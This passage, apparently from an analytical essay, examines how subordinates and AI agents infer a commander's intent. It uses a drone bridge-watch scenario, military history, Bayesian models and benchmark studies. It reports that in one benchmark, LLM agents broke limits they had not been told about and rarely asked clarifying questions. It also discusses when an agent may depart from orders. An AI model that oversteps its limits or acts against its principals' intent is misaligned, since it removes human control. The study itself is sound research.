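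The scale also lists what a robot would need in advance for each type. For type 5, it would need to know the order of priority among tasks, the stages of the mission, and the plan and its end state. For type 7, Holder adds a model of risks and rewards. The list for the bridge order contains a few priorities and limits but no end state, so it would not support either type.

Holder based the scale on published research and conversations with soldiers, and he offers it as a starting point. He did not build robots to test it, and he accepts that some lower types may be harder in practice than higher ones. He did not expect robots to have authority to use lethal force. If they did, he writes, they would need far more reasoning, for instance about harm to civilians and whether to capture or kill.

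### Plain language and a $100 million prize

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) opened a competition with prizes of up to $100 million for an "orchestrator". This software would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed a partner office, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He did not mention the reason for the order, which was also missing from most of the American statements in Klein's sample.

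The sample orders in the guidance to companies are fairly simple. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes an order for vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to recognise a threat, but the soldier has already decided which event changes the plan. The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work when the connection comes and goes, and to show operators accurately what they can and cannot control at that moment.

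The Department of War announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, but it has not yet published results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that it will do so when the competition ends. Evaluators tested live whether the entries reduced the operator's workload and could handle different kinds of vehicle. Software could do well on both counts without inferring a purpose. In a separate Pentagon experiment in January, four drones struck three simulated tanks almost at once, but according to the contractor a human had picked the targets.

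With an orchestrator, the commander could tell the drones, "Watch the bridge until 0600 so that the enemy doesn't surprise us while we withdraw, and stay in your area." A language-model agent would receive the purpose along with the task, so at 0300 it could work out that the enemy at the ford threatens the withdrawal, an inference the weighted list did not allow.

This method makes the limits less firm. The assigned area was a condition that software could check in the list, but in the spoken order it is a phrase, and the agent has to judge how strictly the commander meant it. One agent might stay in the area whatever happened, while another might decide that preventing a surprise matters more and fly to the ford. An officer reading the order before take-off could not tell which the agent would do, and the same model might interpret the order differently each time. The order also doesn't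 explain why the boundary exists, so the agent may not know that friendly artillery could be firing on the other side.

### Who does the interpreting

Jovana Davidovic, who studies the ethics of military AI, objects to giving this work to software at all when lives depend on it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), she considers language-model agents that combine battlefield data and help manage the fighting in the steps that lead to a strike, and argues that they take over initiative and interpretation from people.

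An agent takes the initiative when it decides whether it has enough information, should send another sensor or should ask a human. Programmers can write a rule for when it must ask, but if a language model runs the agent, the model also interprets that rule. The agent interprets the commander's intent when it breaks a goal into smaller ones and reorders them as conditions change. Because it remembers earlier events, it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer.

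She asks only that human judgement be part of the explanation of why a strike happened. She thinks these agents fail that standard even if a person approves each strike, because the person sees only the evidence the agent selected. She compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the charge.

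Davidovic argues that it is not enough for people to exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, because an agent that keeps revising its plan puts too much distance between their intentions and the outcome. She also does not think people can supervise it in real time, because there would be so much data that they would have to rely on another AI.

Mission command also moves initiative and interpretation away from the commander, and a lieutenant who reads an order in a new way is doing what Davidovic describes. But the lieutenant is a person, so human judgement still explains what happened and someone can answer for it. Her argument is therefore strongest on responsibility. On safety, much depends on whether agents misread intent more often than officers do, and she offers no experiment on that. She also says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such systems. Her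 case applies to the unarmed bridge drones only if someone uses their reports to choose targets.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University agree with Davidovic that final approval comes too late. By then, they write, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. They propose building the commander's intent and constraints into the system beforehand, a scheme they call SYNTHComm.

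The model represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, like the mix of low and high notes in a sound. The low frequencies are influences that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each frequency affects the agent's actions. At the bridge, preventing a surprise and staying in the assigned area would be low frequencies, and reacting to vehicles at the ford would be a high one. As conditions become more dynamic, the weighting shifts towards the agent's own responses.

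Somebody still has to turn the commander's paragraph into those weights before take-off, and Annett and Giordano do not explain how. In the Risk study, both people and software struggled with that kind of translation. SYNTHComm is also loosely defined. The article's text defines S(f) as the agent's resulting behaviour, but its diagram caption defines it as supervisory constraints. The article, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, reports no test or simulation. Another account of the model, INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, still calls for immediate human approval of target designation and engagement, which a drone cannot get without a link.

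Davidovic's recommendations overlap with this approach. She doubts that governments will ban these agents, so she proposes, among other things, keeping some of the controlling software outside the language model's interpretation. For the bridge, developers could set the assigned area in ordinary code that the agent cannot override and give the agent the purpose in plain language. A drone could then fly to the edge of its area to look at the ford but could not leave the area. Neither she nor Annett and Giordano tested this combination. The commander would have to choose before take-off which limits to fix in code, and the drones would keep to them even if the commander would have lifted one at 0300.

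## How subordinates and machines infer intent, and how often they get it wrong

A commander may tell drones in plain language why they are watching a bridge, but the drones must still infer what that purpose requires if the enemy appears at a ford instead. Officers face the same problem whenever a plan breaks down, though they have years of common training to help them. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, measured how often officers correctly infer what their commander's purpose requires.

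### Thirty-two decisions in four battalions

Shattuck worked with two tank battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a battalion-sized cavalry squadron, all on active duty. He gave each battalion commander a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. Each battalion's staff had a week to write its own order from this, including a statement of intent. The battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief them back. The company commanders thought they were practising order-writing, and only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the study was about intent.

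Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, events stopped the company from carrying out its task, though it could still serve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide a choice. The battalion commanders said what they expected their subordinates to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders compared the two sets of answers.

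Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 percent. Shattuck then excluded six of these matches. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different answer because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent of the episodes.

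The company commanders whose answers matched first established where friendly and enemy forces were, then went back to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before moving. Those whose answers did not match generally did not refer to the intent statement. One planned to reposition his company when there was no time, so the enemy would have struck it from the side as it moved. A few would not act without more information. Some had reports on enemy units but left them out of their picture of the battle. Others kept to their assigned task after a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger aims at risk, like a drone that keeps filming the bridge. In some episodes the two officers disagreed about what a doctrinal word such as "delay" means.

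Shattuck found no link between how long the company commanders had served under their battalion commanders, which ranged from a week to 21 months, and whether their answers matched. With sixteen people, though, the study could have detected only a strong link.

The percentages are uncertain for the same reason. If the 32 episodes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 69 percent for the 53 percent figure, and from 20 to 52 percent for the 34 percent figure. But the episodes were not independent, because each officer answered twice and officers in the same battalion shared one order, so the real ranges are wider.

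Stewart, the Canadian defence scientist, makes a more basic objection: Shattuck asked whether the subordinate's answer matched the commander's own solution, but what matters for mission command is whether it lay within the commander's intent. By that standard the three "right lines" answers were successes, which brings the total back up to 14, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 outright misses may also have been acceptable, but nobody has checked. Shattuck's figures are therefore better evidence of how often officers fail to predict their commander than of how often they would defeat the commander's purpose.

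His experiment does show a problem with any intent statement. Subordinates need it only when the battle departs from the plan, and by then the situation in which the commander wrote it has changed. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, compare military command with air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where distant supervisors also write procedures that local staff must adapt to events the supervisors did not foresee.

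### Later experiments

*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiment that Holder cites on stating priorities. People ranked possible courses of action in a simulated law-enforcement task, and the correlation between their rankings measured how far they shared an interpretation. Unlike a yes-or-no judgement, this measure gives credit for near misses. The advantage of stating priorities appeared when the mission changed unexpectedly. This makes sense, because priorities still apply after the situation changes, whereas a prescribed action was chosen for the situation the commander imagined.

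*Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* reports a gaming experiment in which team processes were better when the intent statement expressed the goal with authority. But a team can work well together and still misread its commander. At an Australian Army experiment in 2000, the researcher P. J. Murphy gave commanders and subordinates short descriptions of events and asked them to rank four possible responses. In one case, three subordinates agreed closely with one another but not with their superior. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but the same problem could arise with drones that all run the same software, because they will probably agree with one another whether or not they have understood the order.

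In a multinational headquarters experiment, more than 100 staff judged whether statements about what the commander wanted were true or false. They were right about 70 percent of the time, according to Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, where guessing would score about 50. Staff in the non-English-speaking countries did worse than the others but felt just as confident. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements, which required knowing what the commander did not want. Commanders rarely write that down, as Klein's American sample showed.

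Confidence also failed to track understanding in a 2006 experiment with Singaporean and American staff, which Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) describe in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*. Two groups ran the same peace-enforcement exercise. One had email, text chat and a shared drive, and the other also had video conferencing, shared maps and documents that several people could edit at once. The researchers measured how well each group understood the commander using d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for someone who cannot tell true statements from false ones and rises as they get better at it. The group with basic tools scored 1.35 and the group with advanced tools 0.49, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For a person with no bias towards either answer, those scores correspond to about 75 and 60 percent correct. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they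 were.

The tools may not have caused the difference. About two thirds of the first group had served in peace operations before, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who answered in the second. The groups also had different commanders, and the first appointed a "crisis manager" whose job was to make sure everyone understood the intent. The experiment does show that people can understand an intent much less well than others and feel no less certain of it.

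### Two orders seen from different ground

In both the following cases, the sender and receiver of an order saw different parts of the battlefield, and the order did not make up for the difference.

At Balaclava, in the Crimea, on 25 October 1854, Lord Raglan was commanding the British army from high ground when he saw Russian troops apparently preparing to remove British guns from small forts they had captured that morning. He ordered the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry from the valley floor, could not see those guns. He asked the messenger, Captain Louis Nolan, which guns Raglan meant, and Nolan is said to have waved an arm towards the enemy. The guns Lucan knew about were a Russian battery at the far end of the valley, with more Russian guns on both sides of the approach. He sent the Light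 Brigade, about 670 men, to charge that battery. More than 100 died, and Nolan was among the first, so nobody could ask him afterwards what he had meant.

Raglan's wording hinted at which guns he meant, since an army does not "carry away" its own working battery in the middle of a battle. An earlier order had also told Lucan to take any opportunity to recover the heights, where the captured guns stood. Lucan gave more weight to what he could see. He asked for clarification, but the man he asked answered with a gesture.

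On 1 July 1863, the first day of Gettysburg, Robert E. Lee watched from a ridge west of the town as Union troops fell back to Cemetery Hill. He gave General Richard Ewell, whose corps had driven them through the town, a vague order to take the hill if practicable but avoid a general battle until the rest of the army arrived. The enemy looked beaten from Lee's ridge, but Ewell, in the town below the hill, faced Union artillery. His troops were tired, one of his divisions had not yet arrived, and he had reports of enemy forces on his flank. He decided that an attack was not practicable, and the Union army kept the hill through the rest of the battle.

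Historians still dispute whether an attack would have worked. Ewell did not disobey, because the order left the decision to him, but his choice would probably count as a miss under Shattuck's scoring, since Lee seems to have hoped for an attack. Ewell had led the corps for little more than a month. His predecessor, Stonewall Jackson, had been used to such orders from Lee and tended to read them as a reason to attack.

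### Inferring a purpose with Bayes' rule

Lucan had two candidate meanings for "the guns" and had to choose between them on incomplete evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to do this consistently. It starts with a *prior*, which is how probable each purpose seems before the order arrives. It then uses a *likelihood*, which is how probable it is that a commander with that purpose would have written this particular order. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each purpose in light of the order:

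P(purpose | order) = P(order | purpose) × P(purpose) ÷ P(order)

Suppose the drones' software at the bridge considers two purposes. The commander may want to protect the withdrawal, or may want the bridge itself watched, perhaps because engineers will blow it up at 0600. Based on its information about the brigade's plans, the software assigns a prior of 0.7 to the withdrawal and 0.3 to the bridge. All the numbers here are invented.

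The order is only "watch the bridge until 0600". A commander interested only in the bridge would write exactly that with a probability of 0.8. One worried about the withdrawal would do so with a probability of only 0.4, because they might well have mentioned the withdrawal. If the order also includes "so that the enemy doesn't surprise us while we withdraw", the software updates its estimate of the intent again. A commander worried about the withdrawal would add that clause with a probability of 0.9, and one interested in the bridge itself with a probability of 0.1.

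| Step | Protect the withdrawal | Watch the bridge for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the bare task | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Posterior after the bare task | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Likelihood of the purpose clause | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Posterior after the purpose clause | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The software can then compare actions. Suppose moving to the ford is worth +10 if the purpose is the withdrawal and −15 if it is the bridge, while staying is worth 0 either way. If the order states only the task, the expected value of moving is 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 15, or about −1.5, so the drones should stay. Adding the purpose clause raises the expected value to 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 15, or about +7.8, so they should go.

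In this example, moving is worthwhile whenever the probability of the withdrawal is above 0.6. The prior was 0.7, but the bare order lowered the probability below 0.6, because leaving out the purpose is also evidence. A commander who omits the reason because it seems obvious can make a reader less sure of it.

The same arithmetic shows how much asking a question is worth. After the bare task, a drone that could learn the true purpose would go to the ford in the 54 percent of cases where that is right and stay in the others. It would average 5.4 points, against 0 for simply staying, so the question is worth up to 5.4 points. After the purpose clause it is worth only 1.3, since the drone is probably right already. These figures quantify the weighing that Christiano expects an aligned system to do before it asks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a 2026 paper,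 values a question by how far it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. The two measures are similar, but if both purposes called for the same action, the answer would reduce uncertainty without gaining the drone any points.

The answers depend on the accuracy of the inputs. If a wrong move would lose 150 points because friendly artillery is about to fire on the ford, the drones should stay even at a posterior of 0.91, but someone has to know about the artillery to set that penalty. The likelihoods depend on how this particular commander writes orders. The list of purposes may also omit the real one. If the commander wants the drones over the bridge as a decoy and that purpose is not listed, updating cannot identify it. The drones also need authority to leave their assigned area, however high the posterior.

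Language models do not keep a table like this, but Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging what they conclude. Extracting what an order states is the easier part of inferring intent. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a planning system in which a language model extracts the higher commander's intent and the stated tasks from the written order, infers further tasks, and updates the analysis with battlefield information. Such a system can find the purpose when the commander has written it down, but Klein's sample suggests that American commanders often don't, and then the system needs good priors to infer it.

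### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this reasoning to the goals that engineers give machines. Engineers often write such a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. A conventional planner takes the rule literally, so anything the engineer left out has no effect on its choices. The paper treats the written rule as a stand-in for the true goal, written with particular situations in mind.

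Their likelihood captures the idea that designers choose rules that work in the situations they have in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × score of the resulting behaviour)

The score measures how well a machine following the stated goal would achieve the true goal in the designer's test environment. The number β represents the designer's assumed competence, so a high β makes a poorly chosen stated goal very unlikely. Bayes' rule then turns the stated goal into probabilities for what the true goal is.

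In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a robot has to reach a target on a map of grass and dirt paths. The designer writes a reward for getting there by the paths and never thinks of lava, because the maps used to test the reward have none. Then the robot encounters a map with lava. A literal planner treats the lava as harmless and drives through it. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the reward is no evidence about lava. The paper pairs this inference with a cautious planner, which considers a sample of possible true goals and picks the route with the best worst-case result across them, so the robot goes around the lava.

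The bridge order has the same gap. On the night the commander imagined, a drone whose goal was the withdrawal would have acted the same as one whose goal was the bridge, so the order alone gives little information about the ford. Inverse reward design would correctly leave the drones uncertain between the two goals. The cautious planner would then keep them at the bridge, because moving loses 15 points in the worst case. It would keep them there even after the purpose clause had raised the probability of the withdrawal goal to 0.91, as long as its sample still included the bridge goal.

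Staying put is a sensible default around lava, but it can be the wrong one in mission command, where a subordinate who does nothing while the enemy crosses at the ford is also taking a risk. The method of inference applies to the bridge example better than the caution does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both only on small simulated maps.

### Do language models ask or guess?

Researchers have measured something close to inferring intent by giving language-model agents incomplete instructions and recording whether they ask questions or proceed. Much of this work began with software. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, took 500 real reports of faults in open-source programs and used a language model to rewrite each one as a vague summary. Agents received either the full report or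 the summary. A second model played the user, answering questions from the full report.

With no encouragement to ask, the agents almost never did. The researchers then told them that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt). They counted how often each agent failed to ask when information was missing and how often it asked when nothing was:

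| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If an agent asked at random, its two error rates would add up to about 100 percent. Llama's do under both prompts, so stronger encouragement made it ask more often but no better at noticing when it needed to. Qwen never asked. Only the two Claude Sonnet models were good at telling the two kinds of report apart. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89 percent of the time under the strong prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had its best result, 84 percent, under a moderate prompt not shown in the table, which told agents to check carefully that they had all the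 information they needed.

The models did better when they asked questions. When the researchers made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89 percent as many faults from the summaries as from the full reports, and Llama fixed 54 percent as many. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the program first and ask only about what they could not find there, much as Shattuck's successful company commanders began by establishing where everyone was. DeepSeek-V2 asked at once, often about details that a user would not know. The test was limited because the researchers looked for questions only in the first three turns, and the simulated user may be more helpful than a real one.

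These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones still differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions for each of three models, which worked on office tasks with missing information and could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 percent of the way through. A drone that waits that long to ask may already have lost its communications link.

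Prompting alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask clarifying questions either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training instead. Their method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a separate fixed model. It also rewards the agent for asking when the query is ambiguous and penalises it for asking when it isn't. The first reward is a practical version of the calculation at the bridge, with a known correct answer in place of the commander's purpose.

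The largest of these tests also has the most worrying implications for drones. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for a total of 20,160 runs. It scored separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the intended limits, including limits it had not been told about.

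Unclear goals cut the share of finished jobs by 57 percentage points. Some of that loss came from agents that stopped to ask a question and got no answer, and stopping may have been the right choice. Unclear context made the work longer without making it more successful. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2 points, but they cut the share of runs that kept to the limits by 73 points.

Part of the 73-point drop comes from agents breaking rules that nobody gave them, and it would be unfair to blame them for that. But implicit intent consists largely of unstated rules, and the size of the drop shows how little the models filled the gaps with their own assumptions, such as leaving a password file alone. When a goal is missing, the work tends to stop and somebody notices, but when a limit is missing, the agent finishes the job and has no reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate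 that answering the questions the agents did ask would rescue much of the unfinished work but leave most of the limit violations in place. If the bridge order omitted the assigned area, the drones would probably watch the bridge well but stray outside that area.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. So testing a model in one harness does not show whether it will ask when deployed in another.

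### Why these rates cannot stand beside Shattuck's

The 34 or 53 percent for officers and the 18 or 44 percent of missed questions for Claude Sonnet 4 can't be used to decide who reads intent better, because they measure different things. Shattuck counted decisions that matched the one his battalion commanders had in mind. The software researchers counted questions, finished jobs and broken limits.

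The inputs differed too. Shattuck's company commanders had a week to study a full order that contained enough information to reach the expected answer, and they failed when they didn't use it. The researchers testing models deliberately removed information that, in many cases, no amount of care could have recovered. Most of those tests, including *Ambig-SWE*, therefore count asking as the right response, whereas Shattuck's failures included officers who would not act without more information.

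Researchers could run a comparable test on a language model by giving it the same battalion order and the same two reports, then having the battalion commander judge the answers without knowing which came from a machine. They could also ask a question that Geoffrey Hone and colleagues proposed for judging human subordinates' orders, whether the orders use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. That would answer Stewart's objection, because several different plans could pass. None of the studies described here has done this with a language model.

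Davidovic describes agents that could recognise that a communications blackout has made some of their sub-goals pointless and build new ones. The drones need this ability after 0200, when they can no longer ask their commander. *AM-Bench* comes nearest to testing it, because its agents never receive a reply, but an agent that waits for one leaves the job unfinished. No one has yet measured how often an agent that cannot ask chooses something its commander would accept.

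## When to depart from an order to serve its purpose

A subordinate who understands the commander's purpose still has to decide whether it justifies departing from the order. Suppose drones have orders to watch a bridge, but the enemy is at a ford. Even a drone that had inferred the commander's purpose perfectly would need a rule for when to act on it instead of following the order.

### Three conditions

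American manuals give roughly three conditions for departing from an order, though not all in one place: the situation has changed so that the order no longer fits, the subordinate cannot reach the superior in time for a useful answer, and following the order would defeat its purpose or at least not serve it. The last condition ties initiative to intent, and the U.S. Army made it part of its 2012 definition of mission command, which required initiative to stay "within the commander's intent".

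All three conditions seem to hold at the bridge. Nobody foresaw the ford, the link is down, and filming an empty bridge will not prevent a surprise. But if a drone can regain the link by flying back towards the brigade for fifteen minutes, and the enemy needs an hour to cross, the drones can reach their superior in time. One should go and report while the others stay where they are.

Software can easily detect a missing signal and can estimate how long regaining the link would take. To judge whether the order still serves its purpose, it also needs a statement of that purpose, which lost-link settings leave out.

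The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* gives wider grounds for initiative, allowing airmen to act when orders no longer fit and also when "unforeseen threats or opportunities arise". An opportunity is a looser reason than a threat, because the order may still be working when the subordinate sees something better to do. The German tradition of Auftragstaktik went further and made initiative a duty. According to the U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), it bound every officer and non-commissioned officer to do whatever the situation required, "as they personally saw it". This reliance on personal judgment is the weak point of all such rules, because the person who decides whether the conditions hold is the one who wants to depart from the order, and the superior cannot check until later.

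### Two opposite errors

Woods and Shattuck (2000), in *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise*, name two opposite errors that people make when a distant supervisor's plan stops fitting. One is rote obedience, or continuing with the plan after events have made it wrong. The other is adapting without regard to the wider plan, so that a sensible response to the local situation upsets something they cannot see.

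Drones that keep filming the empty bridge until 0600 are following their order too literally. But they may depart from it too far if they all rush to the ford while another unit is relying on them to cover the bridge.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A commander who punishes departures will get subordinates who stick to the order, and one who praises initiative will get more improvisation, some of it bad. Developers face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence a drone needs before it departs from its task. In principle, a good statement of intent reduces both errors, because it is meant to let subordinates adapt while still working together. The German army had such statements in 1914, but historians still disagree about its most famous departure from an order.

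### Kluck crosses the Marne

In August 1914 three German armies swung through Belgium into northern France to get around the French flank. General Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outside of the turn, next to General Karl von Bülow's Second Army. Their superior was Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, nephew of the Moltke who had shaped Prussian mission command. From 30 August he directed them from a school in Luxembourg.

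During the night of 2 September, Kluck received a wireless message from Moltke. As quoted by von Kluck (1920), in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, it stated the intention to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. It then ordered that "The First Army will follow in echelon behind the Second Army", which meant marching behind it and to one side, so that the First Army could turn to meet an attack from that side. Kluck was also to protect the armies' flank.

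The order did not fit the positions of the two armies. Kluck was about a day's march ahead of Bülow, and his leading troops had reached the Marne. To obey, he would have had to halt for two days, one for Bülow to catch up and one for Bülow to get in front, while the French withdrew. Instead, he sent most of his army across the river to strike the French flank and, according to *Timeline*, a chronology of the campaign, left a single corps facing Paris. On the morning of 4 September he radioed Moltke that he could not carry out the order, and that only an advance by the First Army could achieve its purpose.

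Kluck could communicate with Moltke only slowly. Local people cut some telephone cables, and fires and his own troops damaged others. That left the wireless stations, already overloaded with traffic to the cavalry and the neighbouring armies. Operators had to encrypt each message, pass it through relay stations and decrypt it. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, puts the delay at twelve hours each way, rising to twenty-four by the end of the campaign. By then a commander who reported a problem might wait two days for an order in reply.

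Because of the delays, Kluck also thought all the German armies were advancing. He didn't know that the French had stopped the German left wing in front of their eastern fortresses and could therefore move troops by rail to Paris. Moltke realised this and sent a new order on 4 September for both armies to halt and face Paris. It reached Kluck the next morning, but he learned the reason only that evening, when Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch arrived from Moltke's staff.

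By then the French were attacking his flank. Kluck pulled his corps back one after another to meet them, which opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between his army and Bülow's. The British advanced into the gap, and on 9 September the Germans began to retreat.

### Was it disobedience?

Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, thinks Kluck acted properly. In his view, Kluck weighed the benefit of keeping up the pressure against a considerable but manageable risk and reached a different conclusion from Moltke about how to serve the same intent.

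*The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 2*, an essay on a website about the German army of 1914, says that Kluck exploited the order's ambiguity and came close to outright disobedience. It says he could not bear to let his rival, Bülow, get in front. Moltke's chief of operations, Gerhard Tappen, urged Moltke to consider dismissing Kluck, but Moltke refused, citing Auftragstaktik. HistoryNet holds that Kluck simply disobeyed, but also criticises Moltke for staying far from the front and giving his commanders too much freedom. RealClearHistory's *Analyzing First Battle of Marne* (2019) argues that the campaign shows an army can believe in mission command and still practise it badly enough to do harm.

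Some of this disagreement is about facts. Sonnenberger writes that Kluck informed Moltke of his decision when he made it, but according to the critical essay, Moltke found out only on 4 September. Nobody can be sure of Kluck's motives, and in his memoir he was defending his reputation.

The order also had two aims, and Kluck served one at the expense of the other. Moltke's message presented driving the French south-east as the intention and guarding the flank only as a task, and gave no reason for either. Kluck had the impression that headquarters was not worried about Paris. But in his message of 4 September he asked for immediate reinforcements because protecting the flank was weakening his attack, so he knew he was short of troops for both jobs. He also wrote that he was in constant contact with the Second Army. He could have worked out a joint plan with Bülow while he waited for Moltke.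 Sonnenberger himself finds that German commanders saw little importance in keeping their neighbours informed.

Kluck was probably right that the order no longer fitted the situation, but he was wrong to treat that as permission to decide the whole question himself. The defeat does not prove he was wrong, because it had other causes. Moltke had sent two corps from the right wing to East Prussia in late August, and the French commander, Joseph Joffre, moved his reserves to Paris quickly and well.

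Waiting for orders can also do harm. Eleven days before Kluck's decision, General Max von Hausen of the Third Army had to choose between Bülow's request to attack in one direction and his other neighbour's suggestion to attack further south, where he might help to trap a French army. Hausen could not decide and consulted Moltke, but the exchange took ten and a half hours. By the time Moltke ordered the southern attack, Hausen's troops were already fighting elsewhere. His army was split into three groups, each too weak to trap the French.

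### How much latitude to give

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that American officers have come to treat delegation as the answer to every problem of command. They would give each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time. High strategic risk and hard problems favor a senior commander, while the need for speed and poor communications favor a subordinate. At the Marne, the stakes favored letting Moltke decide, but the broken cables favored Kluck. Hill and Niemi do not offer a way to weigh these factors against each other.

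Economists have modeled part of this problem, which Bengt Holmström formulated in the 1970s. Wouter Dessein later compared letting a better-informed person decide with asking that person for advice, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out which limits a superior should set.

We can model the river as a line from 0 upstream to 1 downstream, with the bridge at 0.5 and the ford at 0.9. The drones should be wherever the enemy tries to cross. When the commander gives the order, the enemy seems equally likely to try any point on the line. The loss is the square of the distance between the drones and the point where the enemy tries to cross, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

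If the commander doesn't use what the drones see, the best option is a *fixed order* to stay at the bridge. Its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

With *full latitude* the drones go where they think best. They can see where the enemy is, but their lean makes them always settle a distance b too far downstream. Perhaps their developers rewarded them too much for finding new contacts. Their loss is always b², so full latitude beats the fixed order when b is below about 0.29.

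*Capped latitude* lets the drones choose, but forbids them to go beyond 1 − b. If b is 0.2, the boundary is at 0.8. Suppose the enemy comes to the ford at 0.9. Drones with full latitude would settle at 1.1, which is 0.2 too far, and lose 0.04. With the cap, they stop at 0.8, which is 0.1 short, and lose only 0.01.

The average loss under the cap has two parts. When the enemy appears between 0 and 1 − 2b, the drones never reach the boundary and the loss is b² as before, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). When the enemy appears in the last stretch, of length 2b, the drones stop at the boundary, which is the middle of that stretch. The average squared distance to the middle is b²/3, which contributes 2b × b²/3. The total is b² − (4/3)b³.

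| Lean (b) | Fixed order | Full latitude | Capped latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a lean of 0.4, full latitude is almost twice as bad as the fixed order, but latitude with a boundary is still better than the fixed order. At 0.5, the boundary has moved back to the bridge and the advantage is gone. A limit can therefore make it worth giving some freedom to an agent the commander only partly trusts. According to the critical essay, after Kluck departed from his orders, Moltke decided to make the next order so clear that Kluck would have no room to interpret it. That took him from something near full latitude to something near a fixed order. A limit on how many corps could cross the Marne would have been a middle course, closer to a cap.

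### Adding misreading

So far we have assumed that the drones know exactly where they ought to be. If they also misread what the commander would want, with errors that average zero and have variance σ², the loss under full latitude becomes b² + σ².

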